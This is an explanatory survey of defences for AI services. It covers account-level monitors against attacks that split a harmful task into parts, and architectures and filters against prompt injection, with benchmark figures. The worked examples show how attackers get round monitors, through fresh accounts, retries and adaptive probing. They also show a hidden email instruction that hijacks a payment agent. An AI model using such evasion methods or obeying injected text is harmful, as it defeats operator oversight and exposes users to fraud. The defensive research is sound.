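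The table shows the result for *d* = 0.0506 and β = 1%, values that reproduce the median of the random groupings above. The last column comes from the same formula.

| Attempts allowed per part | Lowest attack success rate | Legitimate users refused at every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.20% |
| 16 | 98.8% | 0.06% |

The last column helps explain the rise in attack success. A fixed limit on refused requests becomes stricter as users retry, because each person who never gets an answer now accounts for several refusals. If the operator instead lets at most 1% of people go without an answer, attack success stays at 80% however many attempts are possible. With five attempts, the operator would then refuse about 4.8% of requests. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out keeping attack success constant as users retry, provided the operator accepts more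 refusals.

Retrying also shows the attacker which requests the service allows, so he can change his approach. The operator can't tell from a refusal whether it stopped an attacker or a student. If the attacker's best approach gets part *i* through with probability *r*ᵢ at each independent attempt, his probability of obtaining all the parts with up to *R* attempts at each is the product of 1 − (1 − *r*ᵢ)^*R* over the parts. Splitting a task into four parts, each with a 50% chance of getting through, leaves him a 6% chance of success with one attempt per part, but five attempts per part raise it to 88%.

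In simulations, an attacker that learned only from whether the service allowed its requests reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

### How actual monitors performed

To test working monitors, Sun and colleagues began with 500 artificial programming tasks that had an unauthorised purpose. A task qualified only if the service refused it as a whole but supplied each part separately, a weaker model on the attacker's side could not complete it alone, and the combined parts passed automatic tests. They then used language models to write legitimate requests for the same parts and kept those whose answers also passed the tests. The main collection contains the 91 tasks (365 parts) with at least ten such requests for every part.

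For each part, they treated each matching request in turn as the attacker's, without changing anything a monitor could see. They allowed monitors to refuse at most 1% of the matching legitimate requests and 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated requests. None of the ten policies stopped the attacks within these limits. The ten include one with no defence and one with perfect knowledge of the parts. The table shows some of the results for a single attempt. The rows with perfect knowledge are reference points that no operator could reach in practice.

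| Policy | Attack success rate | Matching legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Language model judging a summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Comparison with a list of known parts | 93.9% | 1.42% (over the limit) |
| Perfect recognition of parts, separate record for each linkable group | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect recognition of parts, one record for all users | 0% | 22.34% (over the limit) |
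| Perfect recognition and knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The fourth and fifth rows differ only in whose requests the monitor combines. When each account has a separate record, an attacker who uses a new account for each part of a task never completes the task in any one record. A shared record contains every completed set of parts, but many of these sets consist of requests from unrelated users.

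Five of the eight scoring methods used for monitoring ranked a request for a relevant part above an ordinary request at least 96.9% of the time. All eight did about as well as chance at telling an attacker's original request from a matching legitimate one, once Sun and colleagues had removed an accidental clue. A better language model could improve the first result but, under the theory's assumptions, not the second.

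In a separate, easier test, the two best monitors kept attack success low while staying within the limits. A classifier based on word patterns held it to 8.75%, and the comparison with known parts held it to zero. With one retry, both rates rose to almost 99%, and with five attempts in total they reached 100%. On eleven groups of tasks new to the monitors, with many competing legitimate requests, every monitor that stayed within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

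### Why the experiments disagree

These results don't contradict the successes of Brown and colleagues and of TwinGate, because the experiments test different abilities. The earlier experiments test whether a monitor can distinguish an attack from ordinary traffic, where few people want the same parts, while the later one tests whether it can distinguish the attacker from people who want exactly the same parts. An operator faces both problems, but nobody has measured in what proportions.

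The share of legitimate requests that a monitor refuses depends heavily on how common the matching requests are in its traffic. The monitor with perfect recognition and a common record refused about 25% of the matching legitimate requests on the new tasks. If such requests make up 5% of all legitimate traffic, it refuses about 13,000 of every million legitimate requests. In another of the simulated traffic streams, they make up only 0.061%, and the same monitor refuses about 155 in a million. Sun and colleagues warn that a low overall refusal rate can hide a heavy burden on the people who need those particular functions. But an operator who wants to protect against a few rare, very dangerous tasks could reasonably accept those refusals.

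The comparison also does not test the earlier systems fairly. Sun and colleagues adapted them to a common format, and the four that use a language model as a judge were given a small one with two billion parameters. The adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor blocked nothing at the threshold the limits allowed. TwinGate initially processed only the first 64 tokens of requests that were usually more than 1,000 tokens long. A corrected version recognised the parts better but still had no usable threshold.

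The study has other limitations. All the tasks are artificial programming tasks, which makes success easy to check but excludes most other subjects. Language models wrote the legitimate requests. The groupings of users are assumptions, because public data do not show which accounts belong together or who combines answers. The tested service was a commercial model that its provider could change at any time. Sun and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence of how the problem works and make no claim about how often it arises.

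Most importantly, the experiment is set up so that attackers and legitimate users look alike. The testers in Brown and colleagues' study reused variants of their prompts across accounts. Real attackers may leave similar traces, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

### Ways around the result

The theorem does not apply if the service has information that is not in the requests. Proof of identity, payment details or an established reputation can reveal that several accounts belong to one person, so the parts appear in the same record. But the linking has to be fairly complete. Suppose an attacker spreads four parts over four accounts, and the service has an independent 80% chance of linking each of the other three accounts to the first. It would see all four parts together in only 51% of cases. A monitor that also reacts to incomplete sets would catch more attackers but also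 refuse more legitimate users.

The operator can also make new accounts more expensive, which works better against some attacks than others. In the lockout example, an attacker needed about 167 accounts for 1,000 attempts. In Sun and colleagues' test on new tasks, an unhindered attacker used an average of 3.45 accounts per campaign. If an account cost $20, the first attack would cost about $3,340 and the second $69. The price would be a serious obstacle to the second attacker only if the monitor also refused many of his requests and he needed a new account for every retry. Finding out what accounts actually cost on commercial services, and how attackers obtain them in bulk, requires observation.

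A third option is to control what users can do with the answers. The service might offer certain help only to approved customers, or run code in its own restricted environment instead of giving it to the user. This can work even if the service never identifies the members of a coalition. It helps little when the harmful product is information, since the user can copy text as soon as it appears. An attacker could also get one part from another provider, whose records the service cannot see.

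### The privacy cost of linking accounts

Every monitor in this section has to store some data about people who have done nothing wrong. The *TwinGate* paper acknowledges that storing request data indefinitely would violate privacy principles. One of its graphics processors can hold about six million requests, which a service receiving 1,000 requests a second would fill in 100 minutes. Deleting old requests protects privacy but helps an attacker who is willing to wait. TwinGate therefore merges similar requests. It still worked well when it stored one entry for every four requests, but its accuracy fell sharply at one for every ten. The stored embeddings are not readable text, but they can still show that somebody has asked nearly the same question before, which is their purpose.

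Brown and colleagues' monitor intrudes in a different way, because when it finds a suspicious group, a language model reads excerpts from several users' conversations together, and some of these users may be innocent. The service can then refuse to answer a customer because of what strangers have asked, and the operator would find it hard to explain the refusal without revealing something about those strangers.

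A person may keep a second account so that questions about an illness or a legal problem stay separate from her work. Linking the accounts by identity removes that protection, whether or not the service ever finds an attacker. Wrong links also cause harm. If the service treats colleagues who share an office network as one person, their unrelated requests may look dangerous when combined. Strict identity checks also exclude people who lack the right documents or a payment card.

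Sun and colleagues mention a possible compromise, privacy-preserving credentials, which could let users prove that they hold only one account without revealing their names. None of these studies tests such a credential. Until someone does, the case for linking everybody's accounts on a general-purpose service seems weak, because the loss of privacy is certain and the security benefit depends on links that a determined attacker will try to avoid. Comparing recent requests by content, keeping them only briefly and rarely examining any more closely, intrudes less on privacy and catches careless attackers. The case for proof of identity is stronger for a few capabilities whose misuse would be grave, since the operator can ask for it only from customers who want those capabilities.

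## Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Monitoring accounts does little against prompt injection, because the hostile text, in an email for example, arrives through the victim's own account. Developers can put markers around the email or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but the same model still reads the text and chooses the action. A stricter approach uses a quarantined model with no tools to read the email and a second model to plan the actions without reading it.

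Suppose an employee types "Pay the invoice Northfield emailed me today" to an assistant that can read mail, send mail and make bank transfers. Northfield is a regular supplier and the invoice is for $2,400, but a thief with access to Northfield's mailbox has altered the email. He added a hidden sentence telling the assistant to forward the employee's recent mail to him, and replaced Northfield's account number with his own. An ordinary agent, in which the same model reads the email and chooses the tool calls, might forward the mail and will probably pay the thief.

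### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two models and a conventional program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text, so the designer assumes that an injection may take it over at any time. The controller carries out the tool calls and passes material between the models. It stores each piece of untrusted text under a name and gives the privileged model only that name.

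The assistant would handle the invoice like this:

1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and asks for Northfield's latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it as VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for the account number and the amount in VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its two answers as VAR2 and VAR3.
4. The privileged model orders a transfer of VAR3 to VAR2. The controller fills in the values and makes the payment.

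The hidden sentence may take control of the quarantined model, but it fails because that model cannot send mail and the privileged model never reads its output. The false account number does work, and the thief receives $2,400. He doesn't need an injection for this, since the quarantined model only has to copy the number on the invoice.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in 2025 with a similar case, in which a planted instruction changes the address an assistant sends a document to. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes a related leak in a formal model of the pattern. The plan includes replying to an email, and an injection gets the quarantined model to quote the user's private notes in the reply. The notes leak without an added tool call because the plan already included sending the reply.

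Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The pattern also treats everything the user enters as trustworthy, which is wrong if they paste in a stranger's text.

### CaMeL: a plan in code and a record of origins

CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built in response, keeps the two models and adds a check on where each value came from. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. For the invoice, the program might be:

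```
email   = latest_email(sender="Northfield")
account = ask_quarantined("Find the account number", email)
amount  = ask_quarantined("Find the amount", email)
transfer(to=account, amount=amount)
```

A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program. It attaches tags, called capabilities, that record each value's source and who may read it. The account number comes from the email, so it is untrusted too. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The operator might let the assistant read mail at any time but make transfers only to accounts in the company's supplier register. For any other account, the interpreter stops and asks the employee.

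The thief's account is not in the register, so the employee now has a chance to notice the fraud. The hidden sentence still fails because the program has no code that sends mail.

The amount is protected only if the policy covers it. If the policy restricts only recipients, a dishonest supplier could raise the bill from $2,400 to $24,000 and receive the money in its usual account. Somebody has to write and maintain such rules for every tool, which Debenedetti and colleagues concede is a burden. They also warn of user fatigue, since people who have to approve many actions may begin to approve everything.

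*ToolFence* (2026), a later proposal, ties the permission more closely to the request. If the user asks for a payment of $100 to a company called BillPay, ordinary code permits only one transfer, of that amount to that recipient, whatever the tools return. This suits users who state the details themselves. The employee relied on the email for the details, so her assistant would need to get them from a trusted source, such as the register.

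CaMeL can also help with privacy. Reading an email is easier than writing a plan, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer may be able to handle the reading. In that case, the company that provides the planning model never receives the user's mail.

### FIDES: labels that limit the next step

CaMeL writes the whole plan in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planning model choose one step at a time and uses labels to decide which steps are still allowed.

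Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read all of them may read it. For example, if Ann, Bo and Cem may read one document and Bo, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bo and Cem may read a summary of both.

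Before each tool call, the system can enforce two kinds of policy:

- A call with serious consequences may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all the values passed to it are trusted.
- A call may send data only to people who are allowed to read them.

The conversation has labels too. Once the planning model reads an untrusted email, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every later tool call the model proposes. This would block much useful work, so FIDES hides a result in a variable if showing it would make the conversation's labels more restrictive, and shows the planning model everything else. The planning model can query a quarantined model about the variable, or open the variable, which applies the more restrictive labels to the conversation.

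In the invoice example, the decision to make a transfer is trusted because it depends only on the employee's request. The account number and the amount are untrusted, so FIDES refuses the payment under the first policy. A looser policy that checks only the choice of tool would let the money go to the thief. The operator could instead require a trusted account number, which the assistant would take from the supplier register, and accept an amount from the email. Costa and colleagues describe a similar compromise for messages, in which the recipient must be trusted but the text may draw on a web search.

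The second policy separately protects the employee's mail. Even if the planning model opened the email and followed the hidden sentence, FIDES would block it from forwarding anything to the thief, because he would not be on the list of permitted readers.

### What the designs guarantee

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that an agent's tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text may influence which of the planned branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. With suitable policies, it also cannot make the agent send data to a forbidden recipient.

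Ordinary code enforces these rules, so an attacker gains nothing by trying again. In the formulas for limited attempts, the attacker's chance *p* of causing a forbidden call is zero, provided that the code is correct, the labels are right and the planning model's inputs are trustworthy. The last condition can fail. *ToolFence* reports that attacks on CaMeL succeeded 12.3% of the time on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tools. This is presumably because the planning model has to rely on the tool descriptions it reads.

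The guarantee does not stop a supplier from getting the quarantined model to write a summary that omits a price rise, which the employee may then act on. The supplier can also give a wrong value for any field that the policy lets him fill. None of the designs prevents jailbreaks either, since they all treat the user as the person entitled to give orders. If the user asks for something harmful, only the model's own refusal or another control can stop her.

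Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy, which does not prevent every leak. Explicit secrecy requires that if an agent performs the same steps on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, the public results are the same. However, an observer may learn something from which steps the agent performs. For example, if an assistant sends reminders only to customers whose private records show an unpaid bill, a reminder reveals the debt even when it quotes nothing from the records. To prevent this, a system would have to forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

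### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for these designs, contains 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat environments. Testers plant instructions in the data that tools return. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without attacks, an ordinary agent completed 84.3% of tasks, averaged over the four environments, and FIDES with its policies completed 50.0%. The paper's claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent compares it with a basic agent under the same policies, which completed 41.9%.

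Those policies stopped all 152 injections that had worked on the undefended agent. Without them, FIDES let 21 through, because the planning model could then open an untrusted text and continue.

The paper's closest test of the plain dual-model pattern used a version that hides untrusted results in variables but has no quarantined model to read them. No injection worked against this version, even without policies. It completed 46.5% of tasks, though some of those successes were lucky guesses or tasks where doing nothing was correct.

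Other teams have since tested CaMeL. *ToolFence* reports a run on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, but its authors were promoting a rival defence and had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on tasks that a coordinating agent divides among specialised agents. They used MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of AgentDojo, to measure attacks, and used both MultiAgentDojo and AssetOpsBench to measure the effect on ordinary work. Their agents had no policies about data, so the results reflect only the separation of plan and data.

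| Design and benchmark | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Variables without a quarantined model, AgentDojo | 84.3% → 46.5% | 152 → 0 |
| FIDES with policies, AgentDojo | 84.3% → 50.0% | 152 → 0 |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo (*ToolFence*) | 66.3% → 43.1% | 21.2% → 0.0% |
| CaMeL, AssetOpsBench (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 21.6 points lower on average | not measured |
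| CaMeL, MultiAgentDojo (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | lower, by an amount that varies widely between models | 12.9% → 0.2% |

The arrows run from the undefended agent to the defended one. The difference in completed tasks between the two is smaller during an attack, because injections also keep the undefended agent from finishing some of its tasks. In the *ToolFence* test, the difference was 23 percentage points without an attack and 10 during one.

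More capable models seem to cope better with the restrictions. On AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 lost 13.4 points on average. But these models also had the least to gain, because attacks on MultiAgentDojo succeeded against them only 0.0% and 1.5% of the time without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that these models are safe, since an attacker who adapts may succeed more often than the benchmark's attacks. The case for a fixed plan is strongest against an attacker who can keep trying, like the automated tool in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.

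### Which tasks fail

An agent has the most trouble when its next step depends on the content of untrusted text. Costa and colleagues put 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its chat tasks in this category, compared with 10% of travel tasks and 5% of office tasks. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. Once the planning model has opened the file, FIDES blocks the payment by design, because it cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one.

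Other failures come from the planning model. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names, or fetched an untrusted list it did not need and so lost permission for the next step. With policies switched off, FIDES's task completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than an ordinary agent's when both used GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points lower with o1, a model trained to reason at length. Better models should therefore reduce these planning failures, though tasks that the policies are meant to refuse will still fail.

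CaMeL's planning model also has difficulty because it must write code to process tool results it has no access to. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact result format to every tool description before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

Tasks can also succeed for bad reasons. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if a transaction looks suspicious. FIDES showed the planning model the amounts but hid the descriptions. The model treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for. No policy forbade this, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

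### Tokens and delay

Estimates of CaMeL's overhead differ widely. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that, on AgentDojo during attacks, CaMeL raised the average time per task from 11 to 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. Input tokens rose about elevenfold with the first model and fourfold with the second. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a smaller increase with GPT-4o, to 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens for the median task. Both papers propose rival defences. The estimates evidently differ partly because of the choice of model, and also because a median is little affected by the few very long runs that can dominate an average.

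A two-minute delay may be acceptable for paying an invoice, but hardly for a conversation. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) applies the complete-program design to web agents. Its agent writes and checks the program before it touches the live site. On average, a task costs $0.70 and takes 327 seconds, about twice the cost and 3.8 times the delay of an ordinary agent with access to the same websites and APIs.

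### Plans for a screen the planner cannot see

An agent that works with a mouse and keyboard acts through clicks rather than commands such as "transfer" that a policy could govern, and the same click may close a notice or open a malicious site. Its planning model must also prepare for screens it has never seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to this kind of work by having the planning model write out many alternative branches. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

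The CaMeL version reportedly retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but this counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the same tasks, the first attempt succeeded only 28% of the time. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it resends the whole history to the planning model at every step.

An attacker who misleads the quarantined model about what is on the screen can also steer the agent into whichever of those planned branches suits him. In one test, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice got the agent to click on it. Foerster and colleagues tried to catch these attacks by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and by using a second model, but some attacks passed both checks, and stricter settings interfered with harmless tasks.

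### Free text between agents and apps

The guarantee can also fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applications by chat message. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent and the database agent followed their plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its written request to the third agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

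Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. There is always some user request that leads one agent to pass that data to another as an instruction. They propose giving each agent two separate inputs. One is for written instructions, which must not contain anything that came from a tool, and the other is for data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. An interpreter rejects calls that mix the two. No attack in MultiAgentDojo succeeded against this version, and its task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was only 3.2 points lower than that of ordinary CaMeL.

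An assistant that connects to apps from several companies has a similar problem if all the apps write into one conversation. The operator could give each app its own context and let a mediator decide which results reach the main conversation. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) object in *Confused ChatGPT* that a mediator that has to understand free text to judge it must itself be a language model, and that the text can mislead it.

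This objection does not apply to a mediator that passes text along unread. When the planning model has to learn something from the text, the designer can restrict the answer to a fixed type. Willison allowed this exception in 2023. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of several categories, ordinary code can check that its answer is one of them before the privileged model reads it. Costa and colleagues extend the idea by adding a value's type to its label. They rank types by how much information each can carry, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a list to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text.

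In the invoice example, the quarantined model might have to identify which of 16 approved suppliers sent the bill. Its answer carries at most four bits of information, too few to encode an instruction to the planning model. The thief could still get the wrong supplier paid, but he could not add himself to the list.

However, the type has to exclude harmful values. An account number also has a fixed format, but the thief's number fits it as well as Northfield's does. Costa and colleagues left these type restrictions out of the version they ran on AgentDojo because few of its tasks needed them, so their results do not show how well fixed types work in practice.

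Fixed types also help little when the free text is itself the task. If the employee had typed "Do whatever Northfield asks", the quarantined model could choose from a menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email or paying an invoice. The menu covers only requests that its designer anticipated. For anything else, the employee has to read the email and instruct the assistant herself.

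## Experiments on separating a query into trusted and suspect parts

An operator who does not want to rebuild an assistant around a fixed plan can let one model read everything and choose the actions, but change how it receives untrusted text. The operator can mark that text, use a model trained to ignore instructions in it, or remove suspicious passages before the model reads it. Suppose the employee asks only for a summary of Northfield's email, which still contains the hidden instruction to forward her mail.

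### Marking untrusted text

The simplest way to mark suspect text, such as an email, is to put it between delimiters, such as double angle brackets. The operator instructs the model never to obey anything between them. An attacker who guesses the delimiter can write closing brackets in the email, so that the text after them seems to come from the operator. The application can prevent this with a random enclosure, a string that it generates for each request and places before and after the email. The attacker cannot know this string when writing the email. However, the model may still obey instructions inside the enclosure.

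In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) use the name spotlighting for several techniques that mark untrusted text, including delimiters. In datamarking, one of these techniques, the application replaces every space in an email with a rare character, so the model reads "Please^pay^the^attached^invoice", and the operator's instructions explain what the character means. This marks the whole text, however long the email is. The operator can choose a character that ordinary text never contains and delete any copies from incoming text before marking it.

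Hines and colleagues tested defences against prompt injection on 1,000 generated documents containing variations of one injection, which told the model to reply with a single keyword. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, a warning in the instructions barely reduced the attack success rate of about 60%, delimiters roughly halved it, and datamarking reduced it to 3.1%. When models answered questions about the documents, the rate with datamarking was 8.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.0% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo did as well on marked text as on ordinary text in four standard language tests.

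The earlier experiment used models from 2023 and a simple attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, later tested delimiters with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The most successful of their four attacks worked 32.1% of the time, compared with 42.5% without a defence. When there was no attack, the agent completed 77.3% of tasks with delimiters and 81.4% without them. They did not test datamarking, which had done much better than delimiters in the earlier experiment.

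Researchers also disagree about why marks work. Hines and colleagues say they continuously signal where the text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. It attributes most of the effect to the markers breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which makes the model less likely to respond to it but still able to summarise the email. The paper therefore predicts that the method will work poorly against attacks in some languages. If this explanation is right, heavy marking may also interfere with tasks that need the exact text, such as copying an account number.

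*Robustness via Referencing* (2025) describes a related method that numbers the lines of the untrusted text and has the model name the line of each instruction it follows. Ordinary code could then keep the answer to the user's request and discard the others. This works even if the model obeys an instruction hidden in the text, as long as it names the line correctly.

### Training the model to obey one part

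Marks separating trusted from suspect text are used with a model that was trained to follow instructions wherever they appear. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) changed the training as well. Operators can use this approach only if they control the model's weights or the model's supplier does the training.

StruQ combines a program in front of the model with special training. The program accepts the instruction and the data separately and joins them with reserved tokens, which no typed text can produce. It deletes anything in the data that resembles a reserved token, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one match can join the text around it into another. The model learns what the tokens mean from ordinary training examples, half of them unchanged. In the other half, Chen and colleagues added a second instruction to the data, sometimes after a fake answer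 that makes the first task look finished. The correct response in these examples answers the original instruction and ignores the added one.

They trained versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, and attacked each of them on 208 tasks. The fake-answer attack worked 96% of the time on both models without the defence and never with it. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against the trained models. With the defence, answer quality, measured by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's, rose from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and fell from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

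Automated attacks succeeded more often. One used a language model to write and improve an injection for each task. StruQ reduced its success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Another, called GCG, uses the model's internal calculations to find a string of characters that produces the attacker's desired answer. With StruQ in place, it still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Chen and colleagues point out that the automated attacks adapt the injection to the user's task, while StruQ's training examples used instructions unrelated to the task.

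*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get much of this protection without changing the model. The supplier creates five additional tokens and adjusts only their embeddings, about 20,000 numbers in total, until the model ignores injected instructions in StruQ's exercises. The application places these tokens before the input when it handles untrusted text and omits them otherwise, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged. No prompt wording could replace them, because their embeddings are about a hundred times larger than those of ordinary tokens.

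The table shows averages for four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. TaskTracker contains more than 31,000 examples of injected text, and InjecAgent tests whether an injection in a tool's result causes a harmful tool call. The last column and the other InjecAgent entries are averages of the paper's separate results for each model.

| Test | Attack success without a defence | With a written warning | With DefensiveTokens |
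|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 27.0% | 27.2% | 0.24% |
| InjecAgent | 26.6% | 33.3% | 5.2% |
| GCG | 95.2% | 97.9% | 48.8% |

A written warning telling the model not to carry out any instructions in the data made results worse on InjecAgent. DefensiveTokens hardly changed the average quality of answers, but the protection they gave varied between models. On InjecAgent, they reduced the attack success rate from 33.0% to 0.6% for Llama 3.1 but only from 23.5% to 15.8% for Qwen 2.5.

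SecAlign, a successor to StruQ, also penalises the model during training for answering the injected instruction. Against GCG attacks on Llama 3.1, it reduced the success rate to 1.0%, compared with 24.6% for DefensiveTokens. On Falcon 3, however, the success rate with SecAlign was still 81.7%. Operators therefore cannot assume that a defence will work as well on their own model as on the one tested in a paper.

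### Finding and removing suspect passages

If the service removes the hidden sentence before the main model sees the email, it can use any model. It first has to find where the sentence begins and ends. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, do this in three steps:

1. The program compares the embeddings of neighbouring words and divides each sentence where the similarity drops. The hidden sentence should then fall into separate pieces from the genuine text.
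2. A detector looks for the shortest opening stretch of the email that contains an injection, and the program marks the last piece of that stretch. It sets the piece aside and repeats the search until the detector finds nothing more.
3. The program checks the pieces after each marked one, because an injection often contains data as well as a command, and the detector may overlook the data.

The detector in the second step is itself a language model. It receives an order to repeat a secret key, followed by the text under test. If it fails to repeat the key, something in the text has probably diverted it. The third step uses a small language model to calculate

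log *P*(rest | earlier text) − log *P*(rest | earlier text and suspect piece)

Here *P* is the probability that the model would write the rest of the email given the text after the bar. A positive value means the suspect piece makes the rest less likely, so the piece probably does not belong there. The program removes the piece if the detector also classifies the remaining text as clean.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, removing the suspect passages reduced attack success from 65% to zero in the banking environment and from 92% to 5% in workplace chat. The agent also completed more of the users' tasks. In the travel environment, task completion under attack rose from 37% to 63%, close to the 65% achieved without attacks. In workplace chat, it rose from 62% to 71%, compared with 90% without attacks. Finding an injection took about 11 seconds per document on a modest graphics processor and 5.8 seconds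 on a faster one.

All of these documents contained an injection, so the figures don't include the harm from false alarms on clean ones, which could be large. When Wang and colleagues ran DataSentinel, the detector that PromptLocate adapts, on AgentDojo without attacks, the share of completed tasks fell from 81.4% to 36.6%. Jia and colleagues, however, report that DataSentinel rarely misjudged whole documents in their own tests. Their adapted version may behave differently again, so an operator would have to test it on their own traffic.

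Wang and colleagues replace the search with a single step. Their DataFilter is a small language model that reads the user's request and the email, then reproduces the email without the suspected injection. They trained it on about 19,000 ordinary examples with and without injections. Early versions tended to invent an ending after deleting text, so some of the training examples end abruptly. If a tool returns structured data, the application filters each field separately to preserve the format.

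In an AgentDojo test of the filter, no fixed attack succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. Without attacks, the filter reduced task completion from 81.4% to 79.4%. It added less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds per task. It works poorly when the user's request is very long, so the developer may have to extract the essential part first.

Detection also depends on where the service divides the text. Jia and colleagues tested summaries of product reviews in which an attacker had spread one injection over three consecutive reviews out of ten. A detector that classified each review separately missed 32% of the malicious reviews and flagged 44% of the genuine ones. When PromptLocate classified the same reviews in groups, it missed 2% of the malicious reviews and flagged 1% of the genuine ones.

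The service could also process each review in isolation instead of removing any. If the model summarises ten reviews in ten separate runs, an injection in one review can spoil only that review's summary, and no run receives the whole of an injection spread over three reviews. But a later step has to combine the summaries, and a spoiled summary may carry a new instruction into it, so the designer would need to treat the summaries as untrusted, like the output of a quarantined model. Isolation also suits reviews, which make sense separately, better than contracts, where a paragraph may depend on a definition ten pages earlier. Jia and colleagues measured only removal, so their results do not show how much isolation would help.

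### When harmless text looks like an instruction

Over-defence occurs when a filter blocks or cuts harmless text because it resembles an attack. Suppose Northfield sends a genuine correction for $2,100 to replace a mistaken invoice for $2,400. The email says, "Please ignore our previous invoice and pay this one instead." When the employee asks for a summary, a filter flags the instruction to ignore something previous and deletes the sentence. The summary mentions only a new invoice for $2,100, so she pays both invoices, $4,500 in total.

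If the service had refused to open the email, she would have known something was wrong and could have read it herself, but a silent cut gives her no reason to look. The application should show where it has removed text and let her open the original. Datamarking would have left the sentence in place, so the model could have reported it.

Knowing the user's request can help a filter decide what to keep. Wang and colleagues trained one version of DataFilter without the request. That version stopped every attack on AgentDojo by discarding every sentence that looked like a command. Such a filter would presumably empty one of AgentDojo's harmless emails, a to-do list for the week. The request helps less when the user asks for a general summary, because almost anything in the email could then be relevant.

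*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) measured over-defence in detectors that accept or reject a whole message. It used GPT-4o to write attacks and harmless requests for six kinds of assistant, including travel, shopping and programming assistants. The harmless requests contain words that often appear in attacks. One asks for flights to Los Angeles without layovers, preferably on airlines with environmental programmes. A detector that rejects this request leaves the customer without an answer, while a filter that removes the added conditions could cause the assistant to show her the wrong flights.

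Meta's PromptGuard caught every attack but also flagged every harmless request in four of the six areas. Another detector, Fmops, flagged nothing, so its false block rate was zero, but it missed every attack. GPT-4o gave a better balance, missing 7% to 16% of attacks and flagging 3% to 13% of harmless requests. It may have had an advantage because it also wrote the test material.

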